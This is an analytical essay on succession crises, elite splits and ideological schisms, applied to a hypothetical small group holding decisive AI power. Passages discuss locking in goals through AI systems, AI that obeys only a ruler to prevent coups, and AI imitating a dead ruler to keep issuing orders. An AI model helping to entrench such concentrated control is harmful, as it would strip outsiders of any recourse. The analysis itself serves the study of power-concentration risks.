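If the ruler names no successor, insiders know that a fight will follow his death and that the winner may imprison or kill the losers, so some may try to seize power while he is still alive. If he does name an heir, that person gains allies and resources, and would rule sooner if the ruler died or lost power. The political scientist John Herz called this second danger the "crown-prince problem" in 1952.

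When a ruler names an heir, the other contenders learn that they have lost. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, gives the example of Robert Mugabe, the president of Zimbabwe, who made clear that his wife would succeed him. The rival candidate's only route to power was then a coup, and Mugabe lost power. Mexico's presidents avoided this problem by appearing to consider three or four ministers until the last moment, which left the losers little time to organise.

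### Why supporters abandon a dying leader

In selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal because their present leader will probably keep them and a challenger probably won't. But a leader can't keep anyone once she is dead. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, add this to the theory. Let h be the chance that the leader lives to the next period. If she lives, a loyal supporter keeps his place. If she dies, he has only the W/S chance that any new leader would give him. His overall chance of keeping his place is

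h + (1 − h) × W/S.

A supporter's chance of a place in a challenger's coalition would be W/S, where W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. The advantage of staying loyal is therefore h × (1 − W/S), where h is the leader's chance of survival, so halving h halves the advantage.

A dying leader therefore has to pay more for loyalty, much like one whose supporters expect machines to replace them. This gives a sick leader a strong reason to hide her illness. In the earlier example with ten supporters and a selectorate of 1,000, a leader with a one in ten chance of surviving the year would have to pay each supporter about five times as much as a healthy one would. This assumes that she recovers fully if she survives.

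Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the theory on 1,473 national leaders. They used obituaries to classify the causes of death of leaders who died within ten years of leaving office. Insiders would probably notice a chronic illness such as cancer but could not foresee an acute one such as an infection. In the year a leader was to die of a chronic illness, her risk of removal by domestic opponents was nearly four times that of a healthy leader. For other natural deaths, it was about 2.5 times. Deaths in office did not count as removals.

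Economic growth was about two percentage points higher in the year a leader died of chronic illness. If sick leaders also lost power because they governed badly, the economy should have suffered. The higher growth fits the theory's prediction that ailing leaders spend more on keeping their supporters.

The evidence is weaker on two points that matter for a small ruling group. The theory predicts that illness most harms leaders with small coalitions, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe their results that way, but they found no significant difference when they tested whether the effect varied with coalition size. The effect of chronic illness on coups and revolutions alone also fell just short of significance. That estimate may be too low, because the data count leaders killed by their opponents as healthy.

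### Sons, brothers and elections

Medieval and early modern Europe offers a large test of succession rules because the rules were public and differed between states. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800. The rules included primogeniture, where the eldest son inherited; agnatic seniority, where the throne passed to the ruler's eldest brother; and elective monarchy, where a small elite chose the ruler, usually from the royal family.

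| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed by domestic rivals | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Kokkonen and Sundell estimated that a monarch's risk of being deposed at any given time was 63 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election, after allowing for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state. The estimate was 66 per cent when they compared each state only with itself in other periods.

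Kokkonen and Sundell explain the difference mainly by age. A son can wait for his father to die and still expect a long reign, but a brother close to the ruler's age may never rule unless he seizes the throne. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have lost the throne to domestic rivals as those succeeded by sons. That comparison is less reliable than the others, because a coup can determine who succeeds. Still, they conclude that a ruler was safer with no clear heir than with one of his own age.

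Kokkonen and Sundell (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war across 28 states and that primogeniture reduced that danger. They looked at monarchs who died naturally, because political unrest did not determine when those successions happened. Kings strong enough to impose primogeniture might still have been safe without it.

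In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, states that used primogeniture lost more monarchs to foreign enemies, perhaps because eldest sons were often inexperienced or inept. A group with decisive AI power would have no such enemies to fear, so an incompetent heir would endanger it less.

### Rules in modern dictatorships

Hereditary succession is rare in modern dictatorships outside monarchies. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, examined 258 autocrats who were not monarchs and found 22 cases in which a son might have inherited. Five of the seven rulers who came to power before their ruling party existed groomed their sons, and all five sons took office. Sons succeeded in only three of the 15 cases where the party was older than the ruler.

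Brownlee argues that insiders accept a ruler's son when they have no tested way of choosing anyone else and fear a struggle for power. A new ruling group would have no tested method either. In these regimes too, relatives closer to the ruler's age were more dangerous to him than his sons. Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother in 1983, and his son Bashar succeeded him peacefully in 2000.

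Written rules may also help. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that dictators with institutionalised succession rules faced fewer coup attempts, because ambitious insiders had more to gain by waiting. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, found that African autocracies whose constitutions named the vice president as successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions. She argues that naming an heir works only if he has enough resources of his own to deter other factions. Those resources also make him dangerous to the ruler.

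Sharman doubts that succession rules prevent coups. He estimated the yearly risk of a coup in 103 countries and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice president when the risk was high. He thinks rulers name successors once they are already safe, so the rules may only appear to prevent coups. But the same pattern would arise if vice presidents did prevent coups, so his result doesn't show whether the safety or the vice president came first. Frantz and Stein used a statistical method meant to deal with this problem, but it requires something that affects coups only through the succession rules, which is hard to find.

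Sharman cites an estimate that only about 25 per cent of autocracies collapse after a ruler's death, so the death endangers individual insiders more than the regime.

### Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders. About a week later his son Mojtaba became supreme leader. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that fills the post, chose him, according to Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026).

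It was much less clear who then held power. Space War's *Is Iran's new supreme leader taking up the reins of power?* reported that by early June the new leader had communicated only through about a dozen written statements. Hafezi and McDowall's *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026) reported that he also missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral and did not even send a written message. In August an Iranian news agency released a video of him talking to several people, but did not say when or where it was filmed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had led decision-making since the killing.

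An established procedure filled the top post within days, in the middle of a war, but it didn't settle who would make the decisions. The war may also have discouraged insiders from fighting one another, as a foreign threat once did in Genoa.

### Could AI make succession unnecessary?

Advanced AI might eliminate the problem of succession. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) would make it technically possible to fix a set of goals and have institutions pursue them "for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". They count ageing and death among the reasons past regimes did not last.

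The first step is to preserve the goals. Past founders left laws and customs, which their successors reinterpreted. A digital record could hold far more detail, and anyone could copy it exactly.

The copies also need protection from damage, which error correction can provide. Suppose there are three copies, and each has a one in a thousand chance of an error at a given point between inspections. If the system restores the version that most copies share, the wrong version survives only when at least two copies have an error at that point. The chance of that is about three in a million, and with five copies it is about one in a hundred million.

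AI systems would then carry out the goals. People could test each new generation of systems against the original record, so the goals would not have to pass through a series of human heirs with their own ideas. Finally, the systems would need enough power to prevent rebellion, foreign attack and other disruptions. The goals could outlast the founders, but if medicine could also stop ageing, the founders might stay in charge themselves.

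Riedel had set out some of the ideas in *AGI and Lock-in* in informal notes before Finnveden and colleagues wrote the paper. The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in "most important century"* named lock-in as one of the weakest points in the blog's own essay series, partly because no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplied about forty pages of argument, and it makes a good case that stored goals need not decay. But error correction only guards against accidental changes, and someone with permission to change every copy could still quickly replace the goals.

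### Who may change the goals

Suppose the fictional council of nine writes a charter for its AI systems. If changing the charter requires the consent of every living member, each death makes a change easier, and the last survivor can rewrite it alone. If a change always requires seven votes, nobody can change the charter after three members die. The council could replace members who die, but whoever chose the replacements would have the kind of influence that insiders have long fought over during successions.

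The nine could instead make the charter unchangeable and leave the AI systems to run everything. Succession would then really disappear, because nobody would have any power to pass on. But the founders would no longer rule, and they could never correct a mistake. People who went to great lengths to gain power seem unlikely to accept that, at least while they are alive.

Members' values would also drift apart. If each of the nine had a 1 per cent chance each year of coming to want a different order, the chance that all nine still supported the charter would be about 40 per cent after ten years and 1 per cent after fifty. In a regime meant to last for centuries, some disagreement is practically certain. A charter that nobody could change would leave a dissenter with no legal way to get what she wanted, and she might use the machines instead if she still controlled some of them.

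### Waiting for a ruler who never dies

If a ruler did not age, h in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's formula would stay close to 1 forever. Members who only wanted to keep their seats would then have a stronger reason to stay loyal, but those who wanted his job would have much less reason to wait for it.

Suppose an heir values ruling at 100 a year and her present seat at 20. She expects to live indefinitely, values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, and would lose everything if a coup failed. The table shows how likely a coup must be to succeed before it is worth more to her than waiting.

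| When the ruler will die | Chance of success she needs |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 68% |
| In 30 years | 37% |
| Never | 20% |

An ageless ruler would put every heir in the position of a brother under agnatic seniority, who can't count on outliving the man he hopes to replace. AI systems that obeyed only the ruler could make him safe by pushing the chance of a successful coup below 20 per cent, even if no heir was content to wait. If no member controlled the AI systems alone, the group would need another way to give its members hope of leading. Rotating the leadership could do this, as single terms did in Mexico, but with nine members and six-year terms, each would wait 48 years between turns.

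### When one member dies unexpectedly

Even if ageing were stopped, members could still die by accident or murder. If each of nine members had a one in 2,000 chance of dying in any year, the chance of at least one death would be about 20 per cent over fifty years and 59 per cent over two hundred. In the expulsion model, a single death can give the strongest member sole power.

The members' incentive to kill one another would depend largely on who received a dead member's access to the AI systems. If it passed to the chair, the chair would gain from any colleague's death. If each member named her own heir, every member would have a crown-prince problem, because her heir would gain from her death. If the access lapsed, all the survivors would have a larger share of what remained. The group could instead draw a replacement by lot from a long list of outsiders and give that person exactly the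 dead member's powers. This would restore the previous balance of power, and nobody could be confident of gaining from a murder, but the members would have to accept a stranger as an equal.

A ruler's death might also stay secret. For months, Iranians had little more than written statements to judge whether their new leader was in charge. An insider who controlled a ruler's accounts and an AI system that could imitate his voice and face might keep issuing orders in his name after he died. To prevent this, the group would need a reliable way to check that each member was alive and acting freely, but whoever ran the check could declare a living rival dead.

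## Splits between hardliners and softliners as a way back to wider inclusion

A ruler's death often starts an argument about whether to let outsiders back in. *Hardliners* are insiders who want to keep outsiders excluded, and *softliners* are insiders willing to admit some of them. In 1986 the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter argued that every transition from authoritarian rule begins, directly or indirectly, with an important division inside the regime. If so, outsiders might have their best chance of being let back in when the ruling group is divided.

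Softliners may at first be just as willing as hardliners to use repression, according to the original definitions quoted in *Guillermo O’Donnell’s ‘Thoughtful Wishing’ about Democracy and Regime Change* (Biekart, 2015). They become softliners when they conclude that the regime can't last without some kind of election.

The thesis is hard to test, because every regime has some divisions and "indirectly" covers a great deal. It is also little help in estimating how often divided regimes open up. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, found that in up to 49 per cent of democratisations, reform came only after someone had overthrown the old rulers.

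A softliner who wants change also has to guess how many colleagues will join her. Adam Przeworski describes this problem in an early essay, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*. She will probably suffer if she moves and too few follow, but she ends up on the losing side if she waits and enough others move.

Suppose a softliner on the fictional council of nine needs four of her eight colleagues to join her. If each has a 30 per cent chance of joining, independently of the others, her chance of getting at least four is about 19 per cent. It rises to 64 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance of joining, and to 94 per cent if each has a 70 per cent chance. An event that changes what members expect of each other, such as a founder's approaching death or an economic crisis, can therefore start a split even if nobody's interests have changed.

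Przeworski argues that a regime begins to break down when some insiders look for support outside it. If the insiders stay united, popular unrest becomes a contest of physical force.

### Przeworski's game

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Przeworski modelled the softliners' choices as a game. The softliners move first and can either stay with the hardliners or open the regime a little. If they open it, the opposition can accept a few places inside the regime or organise independently. If the opposition organises, the softliners must choose between repression and real reform. The values below are invented to fit his argument.

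| Outcome | How it comes about | Value to softliners | Value to opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Softliners never open the regime | 6 | 2 |
| Broader dictatorship | Opposition accepts limited places | 10 | 6 |
| Democracy | Opposition organises, softliners reform | 4 | 10 |
| Narrower dictatorship | Opposition organises, repression succeeds | 3 | 1 |
| Insurrection | Opposition organises, repression fails | 0 | 0 |

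Successful repression is worth only 3 to the softliners because it leaves the hardliners in charge. If repression succeeds with probability r, it is worth 3r to them on average, which is always less than the 4 they get from reform. The opposition can work this out, so it will organise. The softliners foresee this, so they expect 4 from opening the regime. They get 6 from leaving it alone, so they don't open it.

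Now suppose democracy is worth only 2 to the softliners. They will repress if r is above two-thirds. If everyone believes r is 90 per cent, the opposition accepts the places it is offered, and the result is a broader dictatorship.

If everyone judges correctly, neither version ends in democracy. Przeworski describes two mistakes that could lead to democracy. Hardliners may trust a colleague who secretly prefers democracy to the regime. Or softliners may open the regime because they think r is 90 per cent, then lower their estimate to 50 per cent after seeing the size of the crowds. Repression is then worth 1.5 to them, so they choose reform.

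Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, reached a similar result with a simpler game in which the regime and the opposition each choose between compromise and confrontation. If the regime compromises, the opposition does better by confronting it. The regime then prefers to confront the opposition, which makes the opposition back down. The regime is then tempted to compromise again, so no combination of choices is stable. Hermansson uses this to explain why attempts to liberalise communist countries before the late 1980s eventually ended in repression.

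Limited openings can last, though. The case list for *The Institutional Order of Liberalization* classifies Algeria after 1998 and Angola after 2011 as stabilised electoral autocracies, regimes that hold elections without becoming democratic. Przeworski's broader dictatorship can therefore be a lasting outcome as well as a transitional stage.

### Why insiders have let outsiders in

The best-known explanation for why elites extend the vote is fear of revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that the poor can organise a revolt only occasionally, perhaps during an economic crisis. The rich would like to buy them off by promising future income, but would have no reason to pay once the danger had passed. If people can threaten revolt in only one year out of ten, they can count on being paid only in that year, whereas the right to vote gives them power in the other nine as well.

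Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) explained why an elite might extend the vote without a threat from below. Suppose nine insiders are the only voters, and politicians have 90 to spend. A politician can win by promising 18 each to any five of them. An insider who doesn't know whether she will be among the five can expect 10 on average. She would do better from a public good that cost 90 and was worth 12 to everyone, but a politician offering it would lose to one who promised 18 each to five insiders. If 900 people could vote, 90 would provide only about 0.2 for each member of a majority, so politicians would offer the public good. Most of the elite could therefore gain by letting more people vote.

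Treisman checked these and other explanations against 270 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015. He used eight definitions of democratisation and averaged the results. A case can fit more than one explanation.

| Why insiders admitted outsiders | Share of cases that probably fit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To make a promise of redistribution believable | 5% | South Africa, 1994 |
| To win new voters against an elite rival | 5% | Britain, 1884 |
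| To motivate people to fight | 5% | El Salvador, 1984 |
| To reduce patronage | 2% | Bolivia, 1880 |
| To end a deadlock between groups | 16% | Uruguay, 1984 |

Fear of revolt is a much weaker explanation than it can appear. Popular unrest preceded at least three-quarters of the cases, but in many of those the protesters wanted something other than redistribution, or the old rulers had fallen before anyone introduced reforms.

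At least one serious mistake by the rulers probably contributed to 74 per cent of the cases. In early 1848, for instance, King Louis-Philippe of France refused to give even 50,000 more people the vote, and lost his throne. The two mistakes in Przeworski's game were less common. Insiders chose a leader who turned out to be a reformer, or too weak to defend the regime, in about 8 per cent of cases, and made concessions but then lost control of the process in about 10 per cent.

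The 74 per cent figure depends heavily on judgement. Treisman counted a choice as a mistake if a better one was available, which is easier to see afterwards. A case needed only one of ten kinds of mistake to count towards the figure. A research assistant who independently coded 14 cases found mistakes in 12, the same number as Treisman. But they used the same sources and definition, so their agreement doesn't show that the definition is sound. Treisman also studied only regimes that did democratise, so we can't tell from his figures how often rulers make similar mistakes and survive.

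Bueno de Mesquita and Smith asked which threats lead rulers to widen or narrow their coalitions. Their 2022 study of coup risk also estimated the yearly risk of revolution and measured how coalition size changed over three years. A ten-percentage-point increase in the risk of revolution was associated with a coalition about 0.014 larger on a scale from 0 to 1, while the same increase in the risk of a coup was associated with one about 0.039 smaller. When both risks were high, institutions changed a great deal, but in no predictable direction.

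These effects are modest, and the estimated risks are only a rough guide to what leaders feared. The pattern still makes sense, because a leader can calm the public by sharing power more widely but may deal with disloyal insiders by removing them.

### Spain after Franco

Francisco Franco, who had ruled Spain since the civil war of the 1930s, tried to make his regime outlast him. He filled its institutions with hardliners and named Prince Juan Carlos his successor. He said everything was "tied up, and well tied". Juan Carlos became king two days after Franco died in November 1975.

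The first prime minister of the new reign, Carlos Arias Navarro, offered only limited reforms, and a wave of strikes in early 1976 showed how little they satisfied people. In July the king replaced him with Adolfo Suárez, whom hardliners had little reason to suspect because he had run the regime's only legal party.

Suárez proposed a parliament elected by universal suffrage. The plan would abolish the Cortes, the assembly Franco had created, but it needed the Cortes's approval. The members approved it in November by 425 votes to 59. Many of them hoped to win seats in the new parliament, and the king would be able to appoint extra members of its upper house, up to one for every five elected. Voters overwhelmingly backed the plan in a referendum the next month.

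The generals had understood Suárez to mean that he would not legalise the Communist Party, but he legalised it in April 1977. The navy minister resigned in protest, though the army stayed in its barracks. Spain held free elections that June. When some officers seized parliament in February 1981, the king ordered the other commanders to stay loyal, and the coup collapsed within a day.

Treisman classifies Spain as democratisation by mistake, because Franco chose one reformer as his heir and allowed another to rise. That fits Przeworski's account of hardliners who misjudge a colleague. But strikes mattered too, because they gave softliners evidence that the old system could not continue. The reformers also held the offices with command of the army and the power to change the law, so they didn't have to fight the hardliners for those positions.

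### China in 1989

In 1989, China's softliners held the highest party office but did not control the army. Students began gathering in Tiananmen Square that April after the death of Hu Yaobang, a reformer whom party elders had forced out as general secretary two years earlier. His successor, Zhao Ziyang, wanted to talk to the students, but Premier Li Peng wanted to suppress the protests.

On 26 April, while Zhao was in North Korea, the party's newspaper condemned the protests as "turmoil". Zhao returned and publicly took a softer line, which encouraged the students and exposed the split. On 17 May the leaders met at the home of Deng Xiaoping, who chaired the Central Military Commission. Deng sided with Li and decided on martial law.

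Crowds blocked the first troops to enter Beijing, and General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against them, but other commanders obeyed. On the night of 3 June, troops forced their way into the city, killing hundreds of people and possibly thousands. The party dismissed Zhao later that month, and he spent most of his remaining 15 years under house arrest.

In Przeworski's terms, the opposition organised, repression succeeded, and the dictatorship became narrower. The split encouraged the protesters but gave them no means of resisting the army.

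Hardliners have also won with the help of foreign troops. Linz and Stepan point out in *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation* that Soviet troops ended political openings in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and that the threat of Soviet troops helped Poland's rulers impose martial law in 1981. Local people had little influence over whom foreign soldiers obeyed, and they would have even less over whom machines obey.

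### Constitutions that protect departing rulers

Softliners may be more willing to give up power if they expect to be safe afterwards. The opposition can promise not to punish them, but may break that promise once it governs. Przeworski argued that departing rulers can't secure guarantees of particular policies under democracy, though they can bargain over institutions. In Sweden between 1902 and 1907, for example, conservatives agreed to extend the vote in return for proportional representation, which they thought would stop their opponents from winning a majority.

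Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, tested whether such protection works. They studied the last dictator before each of 113 transitions to democracy from 1875 to 2004 and recorded whether he suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office. Five of 54 dictators (9 per cent) did so where the new democracy kept a constitution written under dictatorship, compared with 14 of 59 (24 per cent) where it did not.

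Chile's military constitution gave some members of the old elite seats in the Senate for life and let the armed forces choose their own commander. South Africa's 1993 constitution guaranteed the old ruling party a place in government until 1999 and protected soldiers, police and officials from dismissal. Albertus and Menaldo suggest that these arrangements last partly because opponents struggle to unite against them and partly because the arrangements give the old elite clear terms to defend together.

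Rulers strong enough to impose a constitution might have escaped punishment without one. Albertus and Menaldo tried to separate the two effects statistically, and the link between imposing a constitution and escaping punishment remained. A year is also a short time over which to judge whether a ruler has escaped punishment. They count both Augusto Pinochet of Chile and Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea as unpunished, but British police arrested Pinochet in 1998, eight years after he left the presidency, and a South Korean court sentenced Chun to death in 1996, although he later received a pardon.

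### If outsiders cannot revolt

Softliners often argue that concessions now will prevent a revolt later. In a group with decisive AI power, hardliners could reply that no revolt would succeed. Reforms and revolts are both unlikely in Buchheim's model of political transitions when outsiders think the regime is invulnerable. Insiders could still fear each other, but Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's results suggest that a ruler who feared only insiders would narrow the group.

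Przeworski's game suggests one exception. Decisive AI power would raise r, the probability that repression succeeds, to 100 per cent. If softliners would rather repress than accept democracy, the opposition would take whatever places they offered, so a limited opening would carry little risk. The group might therefore admit more outsiders than an ordinary dictatorship would, though it could also expel them at any time.

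Some insiders might want to share power because they think it is right. How much this mattered would depend on how many people had to agree. Suppose each insider has a 10 per cent chance of secretly wanting democracy. A sole ruler would then have a 10 per cent chance of wanting it, but the chance that a majority of a nine-member group wanted it would be less than one in a thousand. If each insider's chance were 60 per cent, the chance of a majority wanting democracy would rise to 73 per cent, higher than the sole ruler's. An unusual conviction is therefore more likely to prevail under one-person rule, whether it favours democracy or opposes it. However, people who fight their way to sole power are probably not typical insiders. Accurate lie detection would also help hardliners avoid Franco's mistake of choosing a successor who went on to support democracy.

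A faction might also invite outsiders in to gain an advantage over its rivals, as parties have done by extending the vote. This works only if the outsiders bring something the faction can use. In the expulsion model, adding a thousand people with no power changes nothing. The outsiders' votes would matter only if the AI systems were bound to respect election results, and the rival faction would have a strong reason to prevent that. Lizzeri and Persico's argument has the same weakness, because insiders who lost an election could ignore the result if they still controlled the AI systems.

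Fear of fellow insiders is probably the strongest remaining motive for including outsiders. A member who expects a purge could propose giving some outsiders a veto over changes to the AI systems, so that her colleagues could not remove her without the outsiders' consent. She would need to persuade the others while most of them still thought they might be the victims. In a group of nine, once five members knew they were safe, they would have little reason to agree.

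Even softliners who won the argument might hesitate to hand over power. Pinochet could rely on an army that stayed loyal to him after he left office, but insiders who gave up all their AI systems could not stop the new government from cancelling any amnesty. If they kept enough systems to enforce the amnesty, they might also be able to take power back, so outsiders would have good reason to doubt that they had really given it up.

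## Schism in small ideological groups

A ruling group might try to avoid such divisions by admitting only people who share a strong conviction, as communes, strict churches and small political parties have often done. Conviction can make people willing to give up a great deal for a group, but it can also lead them to see ordinary disagreement as betrayal.

### Demanding communes

Religious communes in the early United States lasted much longer than secular ones. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) describes a study of 143 communes from 1776 to 1900, in which 63 per cent of the religious ones survived for ten years, compared with 17 per cent of the secular ones. The anthropologist Richard Sosis found a similar difference in a 2000 comparison of 200 communes, most of them from the nineteenth century.

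In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) recorded the demands that 83 nineteenth-century communes made on their members, such as giving up alcohol, meat or private property. Every commune depended on shared work, but a lazy member ate as well as a hard-working one. They were testing the theory that costly sacrifices help with this problem because people who don't believe in the group are unlikely to make them, so members who do make them can trust one another.

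The religious communes made more than twice as many costly demands as the secular ones, and religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer. Among secular communes, costly demands made no clear difference. Sacrifice may therefore bind people only when they regard it as sacred, in which case it would do little to hold together a ruling group with a secular ideology. Longevity might also explain some of the link, since a commune that lasted longer had more time to add rules.

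Modern communes give weaker support to the idea that religion holds groups together. Bader and colleagues followed 454 communes from 1995 to 2000, and 86 per cent of the religious ones survived, compared with 78 per cent of the non-religious ones. The difference was no longer significant after they controlled for other characteristics. Communes that owned their land had about 2.5 times the odds of surviving, and the researchers estimated that a commune with twice as many members had odds about 39 per cent higher. Joining fees and shared incomes had no significant effect.

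Bader and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that religion has no direct effect on a commune's survival. Only 233 communes had complete enough data for this test, and the estimated effect of religion was still positive. Religious communes were also older on average, and older communes were more likely to survive. If religion had helped religious communes reach that age, controlling for age would hide part of its effect.

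### Why strict churches are strong

The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained how a rule that seems pointless can benefit the people who follow it. His *Sacrifice and stigma* (1992) applies the idea to communes and political parties as well as churches, and he developed it further in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994).

Suppose half of a church's members are committed and put in ten hours a week, while the other half put in two, for an average of six. A committed member gets a benefit equal to the average, and a half-hearted member gets three-tenths of that, or 1.8. The church then adopts an odd dress code, and the embarrassment reduces every member's benefit by 3.5. The half-hearted members leave, and they would stay away even from a church whose members all put in ten hours, because their benefit of 3 would be less than the 3.5 they would lose. The average among the remaining members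 is now ten hours, so each gets 10 minus 3.5, or 6.5, up from 6.

Strict rules also make outside activities harder, so those who remain spend more of their time on the group. But if a church's rules are too burdensome, even committed members will leave. McBride (2015), in *Why churches need free-riders*, adds that some half-hearted people later become committed, so a church that screens out everyone who is half-hearted may fail to grow.

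This kind of screening would work badly in a ruling group. It depends on half-hearted people deciding that membership isn't worth the sacrifice, and almost anyone would wear odd clothes or recite a creed for a share of decisive AI power. Strict rules also keep out lazy members, which the group might not need to do. If machines did the work, a lazy member would do little harm, and the others would have more to fear from an ambitious one.

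### What makes groups split

A group that survives may still have lost half its members to a rival. Asal, Brown and Dalton (2012) studied splits directly in *Why Split?*, using data on 112 organisations that claimed to represent ethnic groups in the Middle East between 1980 and 2004. They found 52 splits in 1,649 yearly observations, and most of the organisations never split.

Leadership mattered most to whether an organisation split. A typical organisation had about a 2.5 per cent chance of splitting in a given year, but the chance was 11.4 per cent if its leaders had been competing for control the year before. At those rates, the risk over ten years would be about 22 per cent for the typical organisation and 70 per cent for the one with competing leaders. Organisations that used violence also split more often, but state violence against them had no significant effect.

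Competition among leaders may be the first stage of a split rather than its cause. The effect was also smaller for first splits, where competing leaders raised the yearly risk from 1.3 to 4.3 per cent. Having one strong leader may only postpone a split. In a worldwide sample of rebel groups from 1980 to 2014, two-fifths split, and the researchers argue that highly centralised groups become more vulnerable with age, as their members start to blame one another for failures.

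In November 1989, three days after the Berlin Wall fell, the leader of the Italian Communist Party proposed turning it into something new. The party dissolved in 1991. Most members joined its successor, the Democratic Party of the Left, while a minority founded a party that kept the communist name. For *When consensus fails* (1998), the social psychologists Fabio Sani and Stephen Reicher interviewed 26 members of the two parties to learn what they thought they had split over. Members of each party said their own side was true to what the old party had really been and the other side had departed from it.

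Both sides therefore agreed that the party had a true identity, which made compromise harder. People who disagree about a budget can settle on a figure in between, but it's much harder to find a middle position when each side thinks the other is destroying the group they both joined.

The Church of England had a similar dispute about ordaining women as priests. Sani and Reicher (2000), in *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, analysed a video and booklet that opponents produced for a rally. The opponents argued that women priests would change the essence of the Church, but whether they planned to stay and fight or to leave depended on whether they expected to be allowed to make their case. *Should we stay or should we go?* (2002), a survey of 211 church officials who opposed the change, fitted the same pattern. Officials who thought the Church had lost its identity were more inclined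 to leave, partly because they felt unable to voice dissent and partly because they no longer saw the Church as united. However, the survey measured only intentions, and many people who think about leaving never do.

When the Church of England began ordaining women in 1994, it let dissenting parishes refuse women priests and ask for supervision by a bishop who ordained only men (Jagger, *The dialectic of belonging*, 2019). Some clergy left anyway, but the Church didn't split. According to the Church Times (2026), only a handful of clergy left to form one breakaway body, the Church of England (Continuing).

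Whether shared conviction holds a group together seems to depend on what members are committed to. *A Motivational Analysis of Group Schisms* (2017), a doctoral thesis, found across six studies that people who cared more about a goal were more willing to leave a moderate group for an extreme one. This effect was weaker when the group seemed open to compromise. People who identified strongly with the group were less willing to leave. A ruling group that chose its members for their devotion to a cause might therefore be less stable than one whose members were attached to each other.

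But attachment to the group doesn't always prevent dissent. *A theoretical framework for polarization as the gradual fragmentation of a divided society* (2024) argues that members who identify strongly with their side are likely to be the ones who drive a split, because they mind most when their side seems to go wrong.

### One party's splits

British Trotskyists have split so often that a book by John Kelly, a professor of industrial relations, examines 22 separate groups, according to Downing's *Book Review* (2019). Gerry Healy led one of the best-known groups for decades, and his career shows how one split can follow another.

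| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1937 | Ralph Lee leads his supporters out of the Militant Group after unproven allegations that he misused union money, and Healy joins them |
| 1947 | Healy's faction of the Revolutionary Communist Party, which wants to work inside the Labour Party, becomes a separate group |
| 1985 | That group, by now the Workers Revolutionary Party, expels Healy over accusations of sexual abuse and breaks into two parties |
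| 1987 | The party that took Healy's side breaks with him, and he and his remaining supporters form the Marxist Party |
| 1990 | The Marxist Party, a year after Healy's death, expels some of its own members |

The historian John McIlroy describes the first of these splits, the Irish Left Archive's *Workers Revolutionary Party* covers the second and third, and the Encyclopaedia of Trotskyism On-Line's *Socialist Future* covers the last two.

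Healy's power in the party had seemed total. *The Rise and Fall of Gerry Healy*, a history on the Marxists Internet Archive, calls the party the "most monolithic" of far-left groups, yet within months most of his loyal followers wanted him out. It partly attributes their revolt to the defeat of the miners' strike, which had contradicted the party's predictions. This fits the argument that centralised groups become less stable as they age, and suggests that visible unity is weak evidence of a ruling group's stability.

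Kelly blames Trotskyist sectarianism on an almost religious attachment to doctrine, an explanation that Blackledge, in *The Prophet's Children* (2024), calls an "old cliché". In Healy's case, doctrine can't fully explain the splits of 1937 and 1985, which began with accusations about money and sex and happened despite shared doctrine.

These splits are only partial evidence that groups which exclude outsiders go on to exclude their own members. The party that expelled Healy's supporters soon broke up further, and so did the party those supporters formed. But people remember Healy's party because it fell apart so spectacularly, and the Middle Eastern organisations, which mostly stayed together, were more typical.

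### When slight differences justify exclusion

There is also a philosophical version of the claim that exclusion turns inward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets it out in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He starts from an argument about AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity:

1. Two sets of values can agree in everyday situations but recommend very different things in extreme ones.
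2. A sufficiently powerful agent would push the world to whatever extreme its values favour.
3. A future controlled by an agent with slightly wrong values could therefore be almost worthless.
4. So nobody should let such an agent control the future.

These steps apply to people as much as to machines. Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. They agree about much in ordinary life. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which kind of pleasure is best.

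A person's later self can also fail the test. Someone who reads a book or falls in love may come to want slightly different things, so by this reasoning she should trust only her present self. Carlsmith says the argument leads to this conclusion unless something stops it, but he doesn't accept the conclusion and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either.

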